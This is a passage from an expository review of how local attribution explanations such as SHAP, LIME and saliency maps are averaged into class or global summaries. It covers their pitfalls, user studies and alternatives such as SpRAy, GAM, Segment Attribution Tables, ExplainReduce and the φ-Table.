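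Registration can also make an artefact stand out. In *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025), the strongest signal in the maps comparing autistic people with controls follows the outer edge of the brain. This rim may partly come from how the scans were prepared, which includes removing the skull and fitting the brain to the template.

Climate data need no alignment before averaging, because each grid cell is a fixed place on Earth. *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (2019) describes a network that uses maps of sea-surface temperature to distinguish El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, from its cold counterpart, La Niña. The network classified all 168 test months correctly. Averaged over 337 El Niño months, the relevance maps highlight the tropical Pacific. The labels come from the temperature of one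 part of that ocean, so the right answer is known and the result is a good check on the method.

Even this average hides a difference between events, because some El Niños are strongest in the central Pacific and others further east, and the network's relevance moves with them. Each grid cell marks the same place in every map, but the average merges the two kinds of event. *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2020) also shows an average hiding a difference, this time in temperature forecasts. The average of 63 maps highlights the El Niño region, yet for one of the accurate forecasts the network relied on a small area outside the tropics. In *Evolutionary Design of Interpretable Spatial Descriptors for Structure-Property Relationship Discovery* (2026), a study of aligned microscope images, the average SHAP map highlights the area around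 the target, while the surroundings vary from place to place. A single pattern accounts for 37.4% of the variation between maps.

Features can also match across a dataset because each has a name. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Hunt and Harrison, who reconstructed five centuries of South Asian monsoon rainfall from natural records of past climate. Each record is one feature, the same one in every year. For each record, Hunt and Harrison mapped the average size of its KernelSHAP values at each place where the model predicts rainfall. Some records mattered mainly in one area, while others influenced predictions far beyond the region they came from.

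Attributions can move on a fixed grid, even for a single input. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues found this in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which studies a network that forecasts the weather over France. They used gradients to show which high-altitude winds affected the forecast of rain around Paris, then added random noise to the wind data. At moderate noise levels, the forecasts became less than 1% worse, but the centre of the gradient map moved by 10 to 15 kilometres on average, or four to six grid cells. For forecasts five hours ahead, it moved by about 115 kilometres. Averaging the noisy maps position by position, a common way to smooth gradients, therefore blurs them.

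Their remedy is to average locations instead of brightness. They drop the signs, scale each map to a total of 1, and look for the Wasserstein barycentre, which is the map that can be turned into all the others with the least total movement of attribution, measured by squared distance. If one map has a spike at pixel 0 and another at pixel 10, the ordinary average has two spikes of half the height, while the barycentre has one spike at pixel 5, with some smoothing.

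The barycentres were much more stable than ordinary averages when the input changed slightly. They were hardly better at identifying the winds that affected the five-hour forecasts, scoring 0.762 against 0.757, which is well within the margin of error. The method suits features that shift a little, but it would be misleading for the watermark, because the barycentre of four corners is the middle of the picture, where the watermark never appears.

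## Why are averaged maps hard to read, and what do people make of them?

A class map is hard to read because its colours depend on choices the picture doesn't show, and because very different sets of attributions can have the same average. User studies also suggest that the maps people like best are not always the ones that best reflect how the model works.

### What the colours mean

Bachoc and colleagues do not say why their averaged SHAP map was hard to interpret. One likely reason is that a reader has to know which class score the map explains, what the baseline was and whether the map keeps the signs of the SHAP values.

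A network with ten outputs has ten maps for the same images. SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example* draws all ten side by side for each digit image, using 100 other images as the baseline. Because the ten probabilities sum to 1, a pixel's ten SHAP values sum to zero. A pixel that raises the score for "seven", shown in red, must therefore lower the score for at least one other digit, shown in blue.

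When a model has two classes, their maps are exact opposites. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under EU data protection law, includes two SHAP plots of one credit decision, and every feature that is red in one is blue in the other. The plot for "good credit" starts at an average score of 0.7 and falls to 0.32, and the plot for "bad credit" rises from 0.3 to 0.68.

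Even a map for a named class can show different things. According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), a map for "husky" might highlight features that all dogs share, or the fur pattern and blue eyes that separate huskies from other dogs. *CASE* (2025) compared the maps for the two highest-scoring classes of the same image and found that, on a network called VGG, most methods gave maps that overlapped by more than half. A map labelled "seven" might likewise show little more than where the ink is. Drawing the map for "one" from the same images of sevens would help to check this.

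Empty pixels can also count as evidence. According to SHAP's documentation, the blank middle of a zero matters, and the gap at the top of a four distinguishes it from a nine. *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* calls this an essential part of the explanation. But a map computed with a blank baseline won't show this evidence, because empty pixels get a value of zero.

If the baseline consists of other digits, the same red can have opposite meanings. In a linear model, a pixel's average SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its average ink in the sevens and in the background images. Here are two pixels, with ink measured from 0 to 1:

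| Pixel | Coefficient | Average ink in sevens | Average ink in background | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the stroke | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| In the empty lower left | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Both pixels are equally red, but adding ink to the first raises the score for "seven" and adding ink to the second lowers it. Printing the average seven faintly under the map would help readers tell them apart. The SHAP package does something similar for single images by placing a pale grey copy of the digit behind each explanation.

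People easily make this mistake with simpler explanations. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores credit applications. Four of them thought that a feature's SHAP value showed how the score would change if the feature increased, when it actually describes the contribution of the feature's current value. One concluded that three features with negative SHAP values must be too low.

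The maps can also mislead because two plots can use the same shades for very different quantities. Bachoc and colleagues' own map shows changes in the share of "seven" predictions, such as 0.15. In an averaged SHAP map of probabilities, all 784 values sum to less than 1, so the average pixel has a value of about 0.001.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) also points out that a score of 15 for part of an image means little by itself, but becomes useful when compared with the score of another part, or with the same part's score in another version of the model. Stating the numbers also helps. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found in studies with 818 non-experts that people understood explanations of single predictions better when the attributions were explicit.

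### What an average can hide

If a pixel's signed mean is near zero, the pixel may never matter, or it may matter in opposite directions in different images. Averaging absolute values separates these cases, but it doesn't separate a pixel that is decisive in one image from a pixel that matters slightly in all of them. The table shows four pixels in a set of 100 images of the digit seven. The range is the highest attribution minus the lowest, and the typical range is the 95th percentile minus the 5th, which leaves out the extremes.

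| What the pixel does | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Range | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing in any image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 0.2 in 50 images and subtracts 0.2 in 50 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Adds 0.8 in one image and nothing in the rest | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Adds 0.008 in every image | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |

Only the range reveals a pixel that is decisive in just one image, but a single badly estimated attribution would raise the range as much.

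Cancellation is sometimes deliberate. Hinns and Martens score each part of an image by averaging its pixels' importance values before dropping the sign, so that positive and negative values cancel. This is meant to rank parts whose values consistently have the same sign above parts with mixed, noisy signs. It works well if the mixture is noise, but it also hides parts that contain strong evidence both for and against the class. Explaining the same images again can distinguish the two cases, because only real effects should keep their signs from one run to the next.

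Averages also dilute features that appear in only some images. Hinns and Martens cite earlier work that found watermarks in about 20% of the Pascal VOC horse pictures used to train classifiers. At that rate, an average would show only about a fifth of a watermark's effect, even if the watermark were in the same place in every picture that had one.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) illustrates the problem with a model that uses 79 features to predict people's risk of death, trained on survey data from 14,407 people. It compares a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values with a beeswarm plot. The beeswarm plot has a row for each feature, and each row has a dot for each person, positioned by that person's SHAP value for the feature. Many medical tests have a few dots far to the right, so a test with a low average can be extremely important for certain people. These rare large effects always raise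 the predicted risk, which the paper interprets to mean that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long.

Beeswarm plots usually colour each dot by the feature's value, with red for high and blue for low. *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that SHAP uses the same colours for positive and negative attributions, and suggests that leaving the colour out may work better. A beeswarm plot with 784 rows, one for each MNIST pixel, would be unreadable.

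### What developers make of the usual ranking

The usual ranking by mean absolute value does not summarise the direction, uncertainty or stability of the attributions, as *φ-Table* (2025) points out. Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers in 2020, and all ten used these rankings somewhere in their work. The developers used them to get a sense of what a model had learned, check it against their expectations, choose features for closer study and explain the model to other people. Some already knew that the rankings can miss a feature that is rarely present but has a large effect when it is.

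Okeson and colleagues then compared the mean absolute value with three other statistics: the range, the typical range, and the share of people for whom a feature has one of the three largest attributions, regardless of sign. One of their models used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year.

| Feature | Mean absolute value | Share of people for whom it is in the top three |
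|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 0.73 | 20% |
| Hours worked per week | 0.43 | 34% |

Capital gain ranks third by mean absolute value but is among the top three features for only a fifth of people, while weekly hours are in the top three for a third. A developer who sees only the ranking might assume that capital gain matters for almost everyone. Capital loss moves from eighth by mean absolute value to second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses.

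In a second model, trained on health data, red and white blood cell counts both have a large range, but only the white cell count also has a large typical range. The white cell count therefore strongly affects predictions for a sizeable group of people, while the red cell count may matter for only a few outliers.

Seven of the ten developers took part in a second study. Each looked at a notebook with the usual ranking, a beeswarm plot and a scatter plot for every feature, then at one that added rankings by the other three statistics. Both times, Okeson and colleagues asked what the model had learned, how the developer would explain it to someone outside the field and how they would start debugging it.

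Participants tended to concentrate on three to five features when they saw the usual ranking, but became less certain about their answers when they saw four rankings. One said "So now I'm a little confused" and no longer knew which plot to trust. The first notebook had included beeswarm and scatter plots showing how the attributions varied, but participants were still overconfident.

Doubt led five participants to look into features on which the rankings disagreed, or to say that they would. One of them traced capital gain's high position to outliers. Another checked a ranking and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably means the values were missing or entered wrongly. Three participants also looked for features that ranked highly on every list, and became more confident that those features were important.

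The most common complaint was about time. One participant said people in industry are often so short of time that they might not explore the extra rankings.

The study was small and both datasets were tabular, so it does not show how people would compare four maps of the same digit. It also did not score the developers' answers, so it is unclear whether their understanding improved. Everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the added doubt may have come from hearing the same questions twice.

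Seeing more explanations does not always make people more cautious. Xuan and colleagues gave nine participants three kinds of explanation at once. Participants often settled on one and used the others to confirm what they already believed. One participant later saw that the ranking for the whole model differed from the ranking for a single applicant, and found this "very confusing".

In a follow-up study with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues tested a chatbot that tells users why the current explanation cannot answer their question and then offers one that can. It made people significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support. A caption on a class map could provide some of the same help, for example with a note that red does not always mean "more ink here would help".

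### Which class maps do people prefer?

Ahern and colleagues tested class maps of MNIST digits on people with graduate degrees, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each question, participants saw four maps of the same digit, one from each method, and chose the one that best highlighted the pixels distinguishing that digit from the other nine. The researchers excluded people who failed more than one of five attention checks, which left 83 completed surveys.

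| Method | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NormLIME | 939 | 57% |
| LIME | 438 | 26% |
| VarGrad | 151 | 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 132 | 8% |

People clearly preferred NormLIME, but the comparison was uneven. SmoothGrad and VarGrad add random noise to an image many times and record the gradient of the class score each time. The survey's version of SmoothGrad averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad measures how much their size varies. Ahern and colleagues averaged these maps over only ten images per class and did not report how many images they used for LIME and NormLIME. An average over ten images has about ten times the typical error of an average over 1,000.

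The LIME and NormLIME maps also left out pixels that counted against the digit, which the SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps could not do because those methods' scores are never negative. NormLIME's extra contrast may have made its maps look crisper than LIME's. The survey did not include SHAP.

A deeper problem is that people could answer the question without knowing anything about the network. The instructions gave the corner of a four's arm as an example of a good answer, where fours often have ink and most other digits do not. By that standard, the average four minus the average digit would make an excellent map, even though it is computed without the network. The example also steered people towards inked pixels and away from empty ones that count as evidence.

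### Do the highlighted pixels matter?

Ahern and colleagues also tested each method's ranking by removing the pixels it ranked lowest, retraining the network on the rest and measuring how much the error rate rose. If the ranking is good, the rise should be small. They repeated this five times for each method, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels.

NormLIME did as well as or better than the other methods with up to 50% of the pixels removed. At 50%, the error rates for NormLIME and SHAP had not risen, while those for the other methods had risen by about 0.25 percentage points or more. From 60% onwards, SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME.

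The results from 60% onwards are probably more informative. Almost half of an MNIST image is a mostly blank margin, so a method can do well up to 50% largely by ranking the margin last. To remove more, it has to choose between pixels that often contain ink. LIME beat NormLIME in this harder part of the test, although LIME had received fewer than half as many votes.

NormLIME's advantage over LIME was larger when Ahern and colleagues removed outputs of the network's second convolutional layer instead of pixels. With 80% of the outputs removed, the error rate had not risen with NormLIME but had risen by 0.3 points with LIME. However, these outputs are features inside the network and do not appear in a map of pixels.

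Retraining also doesn't test whether a ranking describes the original network. Ahern and colleagues say they retrained to measure how important the removed features are for prediction, rather than how much one trained model relies on them. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, but the network uses only one. A ranking that puts the unused pixel first and the used one last is wrong about this network. Yet removing the used pixel does no harm, because the retrained network can learn from the other one.

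### Why a clear map need not be faithful

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the model's output, and no others. Viewers can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, because they don't know which regions influence the output. The paper cites earlier tests by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some methods' maps can be insensitive to the model's parameters.

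The same test would work for a class map. One could replace the network's learned weights with random ones and draw the map again. If the new map still looked like a seven, the original would mostly reflect the shape of the digits rather than what the network had learned.

In some cases the tidier map is less faithful. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares two methods on 200 photographs of hand signs. Grad-CAM++ drew compact maps that closely followed the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps covered the whole hand and some of the surroundings. When the network was given only the region Grad-CAM++ highlighted, its confidence fell by 97% on average. The paper concludes that the network also uses the context that the sharper maps leave out. However, larger regions tend to score better on this measure, so part of the drop may be due to how little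 of the image remained.

People's preferences also don't reliably show how useful a map is to them. Prabhakaran and colleagues asked 43 people to choose the best explanation of single photographs. They chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of the trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. But when people saw only the parts of the image that a method had highlighted, they guessed the object correctly 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP.

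*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compares maps from networks trained in three ways, one of which smooths the network's internal features. In a side-by-side choice, 58% of participants found the maps from the smoothed network easiest to understand. They praised these maps for having little noise and matching the object, which suggests that people look for these qualities. By those criteria, a misleading map centred on the object would rate higher than an accurate map of a network that relies on the background.

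*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines this gap by training networks with guidance about which parts of an image to use. Networks with more plausible explanations did not necessarily rely less on shortcuts, nor did networks that behaved better necessarily have more plausible explanations. In one setting, training improved the network's accuracy and its preference for the foreground, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods.

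A baseline that makes an explanation more faithful to the model can also make it less clear. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 analysts review cases from five tabular datasets, including real financial transactions checked for fraud. Over 3,735 reviews, they compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in missing features. Filling in zeros scored best on a test that removes the most important features first, but analysts found it the most confusing, with odds of a "clear" rating 43% below average. Drawing each missing feature separately from the data scored worse on the removal test, but its odds of a "clear" rating were 52% above average.

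None of the eight versions reliably made the analysts more accurate, though several made them more confident. Good explanations can also lower trust, which makes trust a poor guide to their quality. Kaufman and colleagues found that when a model was biased, people who better understood its explanations trusted the model less.

A more informative study would test what people learn from a summary, as well as what they like. *INSIGHTS* (2026) describes such a test for models that make predictions from time series, using summaries of selected examples instead of averages. In the test, 103 people tried to identify how a model behaves, and a naive choice would have been right 33% of the time. People who saw examples chosen by the INSIGHTS method were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for an older method called ProtoDash, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

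## What can be used instead of a single average?

Alternatives to a single average map include grouping similar explanations, averaging over named parts of the image, and keeping a few representative explanations. These methods reduce some of the blur and cancellation, and a few also require less computation, but each has its own weaknesses.

### Grouping similar explanations

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts the heatmaps of a class into groups, ideally one for each way the model recognises the class. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to find models that get the right answers for the wrong reasons.

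The method works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap for every image of the class with layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to one another.
4. Use the similarities to estimate how many groups there are, and sort the heatmaps into them.
5. Look at a few images from each group to see what they have in common.

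Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula for the similarity in step 3:

$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of pixel scores in heatmap i, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Step 4 puts the similarities into a matrix S and computes the eigenvalues of $I-D^{-1}S$, where the diagonal matrix D holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others. If the heatmaps form k groups with no similarity between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. Real groups overlap a little, so one looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

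Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on Pascal VOC photographs. The horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other signs of riding. In the other two, it responded to the copyright watermark on about a fifth of the pictures. Removing the watermark considerably weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

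A second discovery is better evidence for SpRAy, because the team had already noticed the watermark by reading individual heatmaps. They had also trained a neural network that accepts only square images, so they padded the edges of the photographs. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the team found using SpRAy that the network relied on it to recognise aeroplanes. They had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

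The watermarked pictures ended up in two groups because some were in portrait format and others in landscape format. Hinns and Martens show the same weakness with MNIST digits placed in one of four corners. SpRAy grouped these images by corner rather than by digit shape.

The reason is that the similarity formula compares heatmaps pixel by pixel. Suppose a watermark is one pixel with a score of 0.6, and every other pixel scores zero. Two heatmaps with the watermark in different places have a squared distance of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, whether the watermarks are one pixel apart or in opposite corners. A heatmap without a watermark has a squared distance of 0.36 from either one. The formula therefore treats two watermarked images as less alike than a watermarked image and an unmarked one. Shrinking the heatmaps helps with shifts of a few pixels, but not with a watermark that moves between corners.

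One alternative is to group attributions for the network's inner channels instead of its pixels. Some channels respond to a particular thing, such as a watermark, and averaging over a channel's positions removes information about where that thing was in the image. Delzer and Bender tried this, along with many other settings, when using SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a known shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. The results were still mixed across nine variants of five datasets, most with only eight training images in each group that broke the usual pattern.

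Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels for four of the nine variants, including both in which the network had to recognise blond hair and could use the person's gender as a shortcut. Some of the successes took extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who did not already know about the shortcut could have repeated those results.

Reading the eigenvalues by hand is also impractical for datasets with many classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) therefore extends SpRAy by running an ordinary clustering algorithm on the coordinates that step 4 produces. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes programs that carry out the whole workflow.

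### Groups with a stated size

Global Attribution Mapping, or GAM, gives one typical explanation for each group and the share of the data in that group. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, designed it for features with a fixed meaning, such as columns in a table, rather than pixels. GAM drops the signs of the attributions and rescales each explanation so that its values sum to 1. It then groups explanations that rank the features similarly. The typical explanation is the member of the group with the smallest total distance to the others, so it always describes a real case.

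Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data with two features, A and B. Only A was informative for half of the 2,000 test cases, and only B for the other half. With LIME explanations, GAM found groups of 953 and 1,047 cases. When A was the informative feature in 75% of cases, its group contained 72% of them. But the result depends on the local method. With Integrated Gradients, the same evenly split data produced groups of 610 and 1,390, and the sizes varied greatly with the baseline.

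The way GAM measures distance is also a problem. If feature i has a share $\pi_i$ of the importance in one explanation and $\sigma_i$ in another, one of its two distance formulas is

$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\sum_{i<j} w_i\,w_j\,\mathbf{1}[\text{i and j are in opposite orders}],\qquad w_i=\pi_i\,\sigma_i$$

Suppose the watermark has all the importance in one image and the horse's mane has all of it in another. Every $w_i$ is then zero, so GAM's distance between the two explanations is zero, as if they were identical. The nearly identical shares (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) have a distance of about 0.06. GAM's other formula also gives zero for the watermark and the mane. This flaw had little effect in the artificial test, where both features always had some importance. It would matter much more for heatmaps, in which many pixels score exactly zero.

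Because GAM drops the signs, it would also group sevens whose crossbar counts in their favour with sevens whose crossbar counts against them. SpRAy can separate the two groups if the heatmaps are signed.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran two small user studies. In the first, 55 crowd workers saw a bar chart of GAM's results for a credit model and had to remove the three least important features. In 94% of cases they chose the three that were random noise, which mainly shows that the chart was easy to read. In the second, 55 credit-modelling practitioners compared GAM with submodular pick. They split almost equally among GAM, submodular pick and no preference.

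### Averaging over named parts

If a watermark's position varies between images, one can average the attributions over the watermark itself in each image. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) did this in *Global Saliency* for the ink marks that show where to take a skin biopsy. Ink appeared in 48% of their photographs of moles but in 76% of those of actinic keratosis, a skin condition, so a network could use it to help make the diagnosis.

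In one study, researchers trained a second network to find the inked pixels in 12,563 photographs and averaged the attributions over those pixels. They then compared the scores of networks trained on different versions of the data, including one in which ink was equally common in every diagnosis. A higher score for the network trained on the original data would suggest that it had learned to use the ink. The weakness of this method is that one must already suspect the ink and train a network to find it.

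Counterfactual frequency tables, from Hinns and Martens, cover many parts at once and don't use attributions. A segmentation model divides each image into named parts, such as "rock" or "tree". The method edits one part at a time, by blurring it, recolouring it or having a generative model paint over it, and counts how often editing a part with a given name changes the predicted class.

Hinns and Martens tried this on a dataset of photographs of actions, in which nearly all the training pictures of climbing show natural rock. Their network was 99% accurate on the training pictures but only 21% accurate on test pictures with different surroundings. Using only the training pictures, they found that 46% of the edits that changed a prediction of "climbing" were edits to rock.

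Edits can also reveal things that a heatmap can't. In another test, each MNIST digit had its own background colour. Changing the colour changed the prediction in every image. A heatmap would probably have highlighted the background without showing that its colour mattered.

Rare features are harder to spot. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures used to train a network that separates horses from zebras. The result depends on which images one counts:

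| Part | Edit changed the class, as a share of all images | Edit changed the class, as a share of images containing the part |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |

The watermark ranks first in the second column, narrowly ahead of banners (23.8%) and rock (21.7%), so someone who did not know about the watermark might not have singled it out.

The edits can have side effects too. When a generative model painted grass over the water around a boat, it also changed the passengers' faces and added text to the picture. Because Hinns and Martens edit only one part at a time, they can also miss redundant parts. If the watermark and the mane are each enough for the network to predict "horse", editing only one of them won't change the prediction.

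### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens later returned to attributions with Segment Attribution Tables, which extend the averaging in *Global Saliency* to many named parts. If part i covers the set of pixels $M_i$, and $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel p, the part's score in one image is

$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{p\in M_i}A_p$$

They then drop the sign of the score. The attributions can come from any method that produces a heatmap, including LIME and SHAP.

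Dividing by the number of pixels favours small, bright parts. A watermark of 100 pixels that average 0.02 scores higher than a mane of 2,000 pixels that average 0.01, although the mane's total is ten times as large (20 against 2). For SHAP values, the total is more meaningful because it is the part's share of the change in the model's output. The tables also record each part's total and size.

Scores from many images can be combined in two ways. Relative aggregation averages a part's score over only the images that contain it, while absolute aggregation counts the part as zero wherever it is missing. In one of the watermark tests, the relative scores were 0.0135 for the watermark and 0.0051 for the mane. If only a fifth of the images had a watermark and all of them had a mane, absolute aggregation would reduce the watermark's score to 0.0027, below the mane's. Relative aggregation is therefore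 better for finding rare shortcuts but, like average importance, it can also rank a part found in only one or two images at the top. Reporting the number of images beside each score, as Hinns and Martens do in some of their charts, helps identify such cases.

Hinns and Martens first tested the tables on the image network VGG16, with 100 ImageNet photographs each of chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. They asked ChatGPT to suggest twelve characteristic parts for each class, edited the lists, and used a segmentation model to look for those parts. For chihuahuas, the most important parts all belonged to the face, with the eyes first. Six attribution methods largely agreed on the ranking. But Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can be misleading. Their charts rank a part last in every image where the segmentation model did not find it, so parts that are easy to detect rank higher with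 every method.

The second test used the photographs of actions again. Hinns and Martens compared a network trained on the original pictures with one whose training set also included some of the test pictures. The second network gave more importance to the person in all three classes they looked at (climbing, diving and fishing), and generally less to rock, water and sea. But the person was the most important part in only one of the six rankings. The second network's training also included random cropping and flipping, so the added pictures may not account for the whole difference.

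For the third test, they put watermarks in a random corner of some zebra pictures and trained a series of networks to tell zebras from horses, varying the share of zebra pictures with a watermark. They then explained each network's predictions on a test set in which every zebra picture had a watermark.

The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the training zebras had it. Its effect on accuracy became clear later. When 25% had a watermark, its average rank among the twelve parts was already about 2.3, but the network was only 3.6 percentage points more accurate on the watermarked test set than on a clean one. At higher shares, the rank rose to about 1.5 and the accuracy gap to 50 points. By then the network was classifying every picture with a watermark as a zebra and every picture without one as a horse.

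This is good evidence that averaging over a named part can reveal a shortcut that moves between corners, which a class map would split into four faint spots. It is weaker evidence that the method can find an unknown shortcut, because Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of parts themselves. Without that prompt, the segmentation model might have treated the watermark as part of the grass.

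Errors in the attribution method also affect the scores. The highest values in a heatmap often fall on the edges of objects, so Hinns and Martens widened every part by two pixels to include those edges. A LIME superpixel that covered both the watermark and some grass would cause a bigger problem.

### Keeping a few local models

A local model that LIME fits to one case should also work for similar cases, so many of the local models are probably redundant. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) chooses a few of them to represent the rest. For example, the model f(x) = |x| has a slope of −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and these average to zero over inputs spread evenly around zero. ExplainReduce would instead keep two lines, y = −x and y = x, which together describe the model exactly.

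To choose them, it applies every local model to every case and records how far its prediction is from that of the original model. For a set S of local models, let C(S) be the share of cases that at least one of them predicts to within a chosen error. Let L(S) be the average error when each case uses the best model in S, and let $L_0$ be the error of a simple starting point. The version that performed best overall maximises

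$$U(S)=\lambda\,C(S)+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{L_0-L(S)}{L_0}$$

with λ set to 0.5. It adds one model at a time, always the one that raises U the most. This carries the same 63% guarantee as submodular pick, but ExplainReduce chooses explanations that predict well rather than ones that cover important features.

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on twelve tabular datasets with several local methods, including LIME and SHAP. In the examples they highlight, five local models predicted new cases about as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better. Generating 500 explanations from a random sample of the data was also enough. ExplainReduce selected the local models in seconds, whereas two competing methods took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

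Matching the full set of local models is not always a high standard. On census data about income, a single linear model for everyone predicted new cases better than the full set did, although it covered only about 60% of the cases. This may be partly because the full set predicts each new case with the local model of its nearest neighbour in the data, which may not fit the new case.

The method can also miss rare cases. If a feature matters in only one case in a thousand, covering that case raises C(S) by 0.001, so the method will usually choose a model that covers more cases. But one can list the cases that none of the chosen models predicts well and examine them separately.

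LIME's default image explanations would not work with ExplainReduce, because every image has its own patches. One would first have to divide every image into the same grid, or into parts with the same names.

### Adding direction and uncertainty

The *φ-Table* keeps the usual SHAP ranking but adds information that an average leaves out. It selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from them. For each feature, the table gives the regression coefficient, its confidence interval and how much the coefficient changes when the data are resampled. It also gives the share of variation in the model's output that the regression explains.

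Here are two rows from the example on Californian house prices:

| Feature | SHAP importance | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 |

Average occupancy has the second-highest SHAP importance, but the regression doesn't show whether higher occupancy goes with higher or lower predictions. This can happen when a feature raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others. For example, if a model's output depends on x², and x is equally likely to be positive or negative, x can be very important and still have a coefficient of zero.

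Features with no clear direction were common in some tests. On bicycle hire data, they made up 36% of the selected features, and the regression explained only 40% of the variation in the model's output. On power plant data, every selected feature had a clear direction, and the regression explained 98% of the variation.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because they don't account for the features having been chosen using the same data. The resampling repeats only the regression, not the SHAP ranking, so it doesn't show whether a different sample would have led to different features. All the tests used tabular data and models that predict a number. The method would be harder to apply to images, because neighbouring pixels are correlated, which makes regression coefficients unstable.

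### Which problems remain?

Most of these methods still need a local explanation for every image they summarise, so their computing time depends mainly on the local method. At the speed of the original MNIST comparison, ExplainReduce's 500 explanations would take about three and a half hours with LIME, compared with 68 hours for the whole test set. Editing twelve named parts takes twelve runs of the classifier per image, while LIME uses 1,000 by default, although generating the edited images can be slow.

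| Method | Blur from movement | Cancellation | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Remains, because groups can follow position | Reduced if the heatmaps have signs | Can appear as a separate group, but very small groups are hard to find |
| GAM | Remains for pixels | Avoided, but direction is lost | Need enough groups to show up |
| Counterfactual frequency tables | Removed for named parts | Avoided | Visible when counting only images that contain the part |
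| Segment Attribution Tables | Removed for named parts | Remains within each part | Visible with relative aggregation |
| ExplainReduce | Remains unless features match across images | Avoided by keeping opposing models | Often dropped, but can be listed |
| φ-table | Remains for pixels | Exposed by a weak coefficient | Remain hidden |

SHAP could use named parts of an image as its features. Twelve parts have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to compute exact SHAP values for a single baseline, and "watermark" would mean the same thing in every image. ExplainReduce and the φ-table could then treat a set of images much like a table. Hinns and Martens describe an earlier method, Explain Any Concept, that already estimates Shapley values for image segments. But its segmentation model doesn't name the segments, so they can't be matched directly from one image to the next.

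## Can averaged local explanations answer questions about the whole model?

An average of SHAP values shows which features move a model's output over a given set of data. If the explained output is the model's error, the average shows which features the model needs to be accurate. It can't establish that the model ignores a feature, or that anything holds for every possible input. These are separate questions, and each needs its own method:

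| Question about a digit classifier | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Which pixels move the score for "seven" on these images? | The signed mean of SHAP values, relative to a baseline |
| Does the model ignore this pixel? | Changing the pixel and running the model again |
| Which pixels does the model need to be accurate? | Measures based on the model's error, such as SAGE |
| Which pixels determine the prediction for every possible image? | Logical proof |

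### What moves the output on average?

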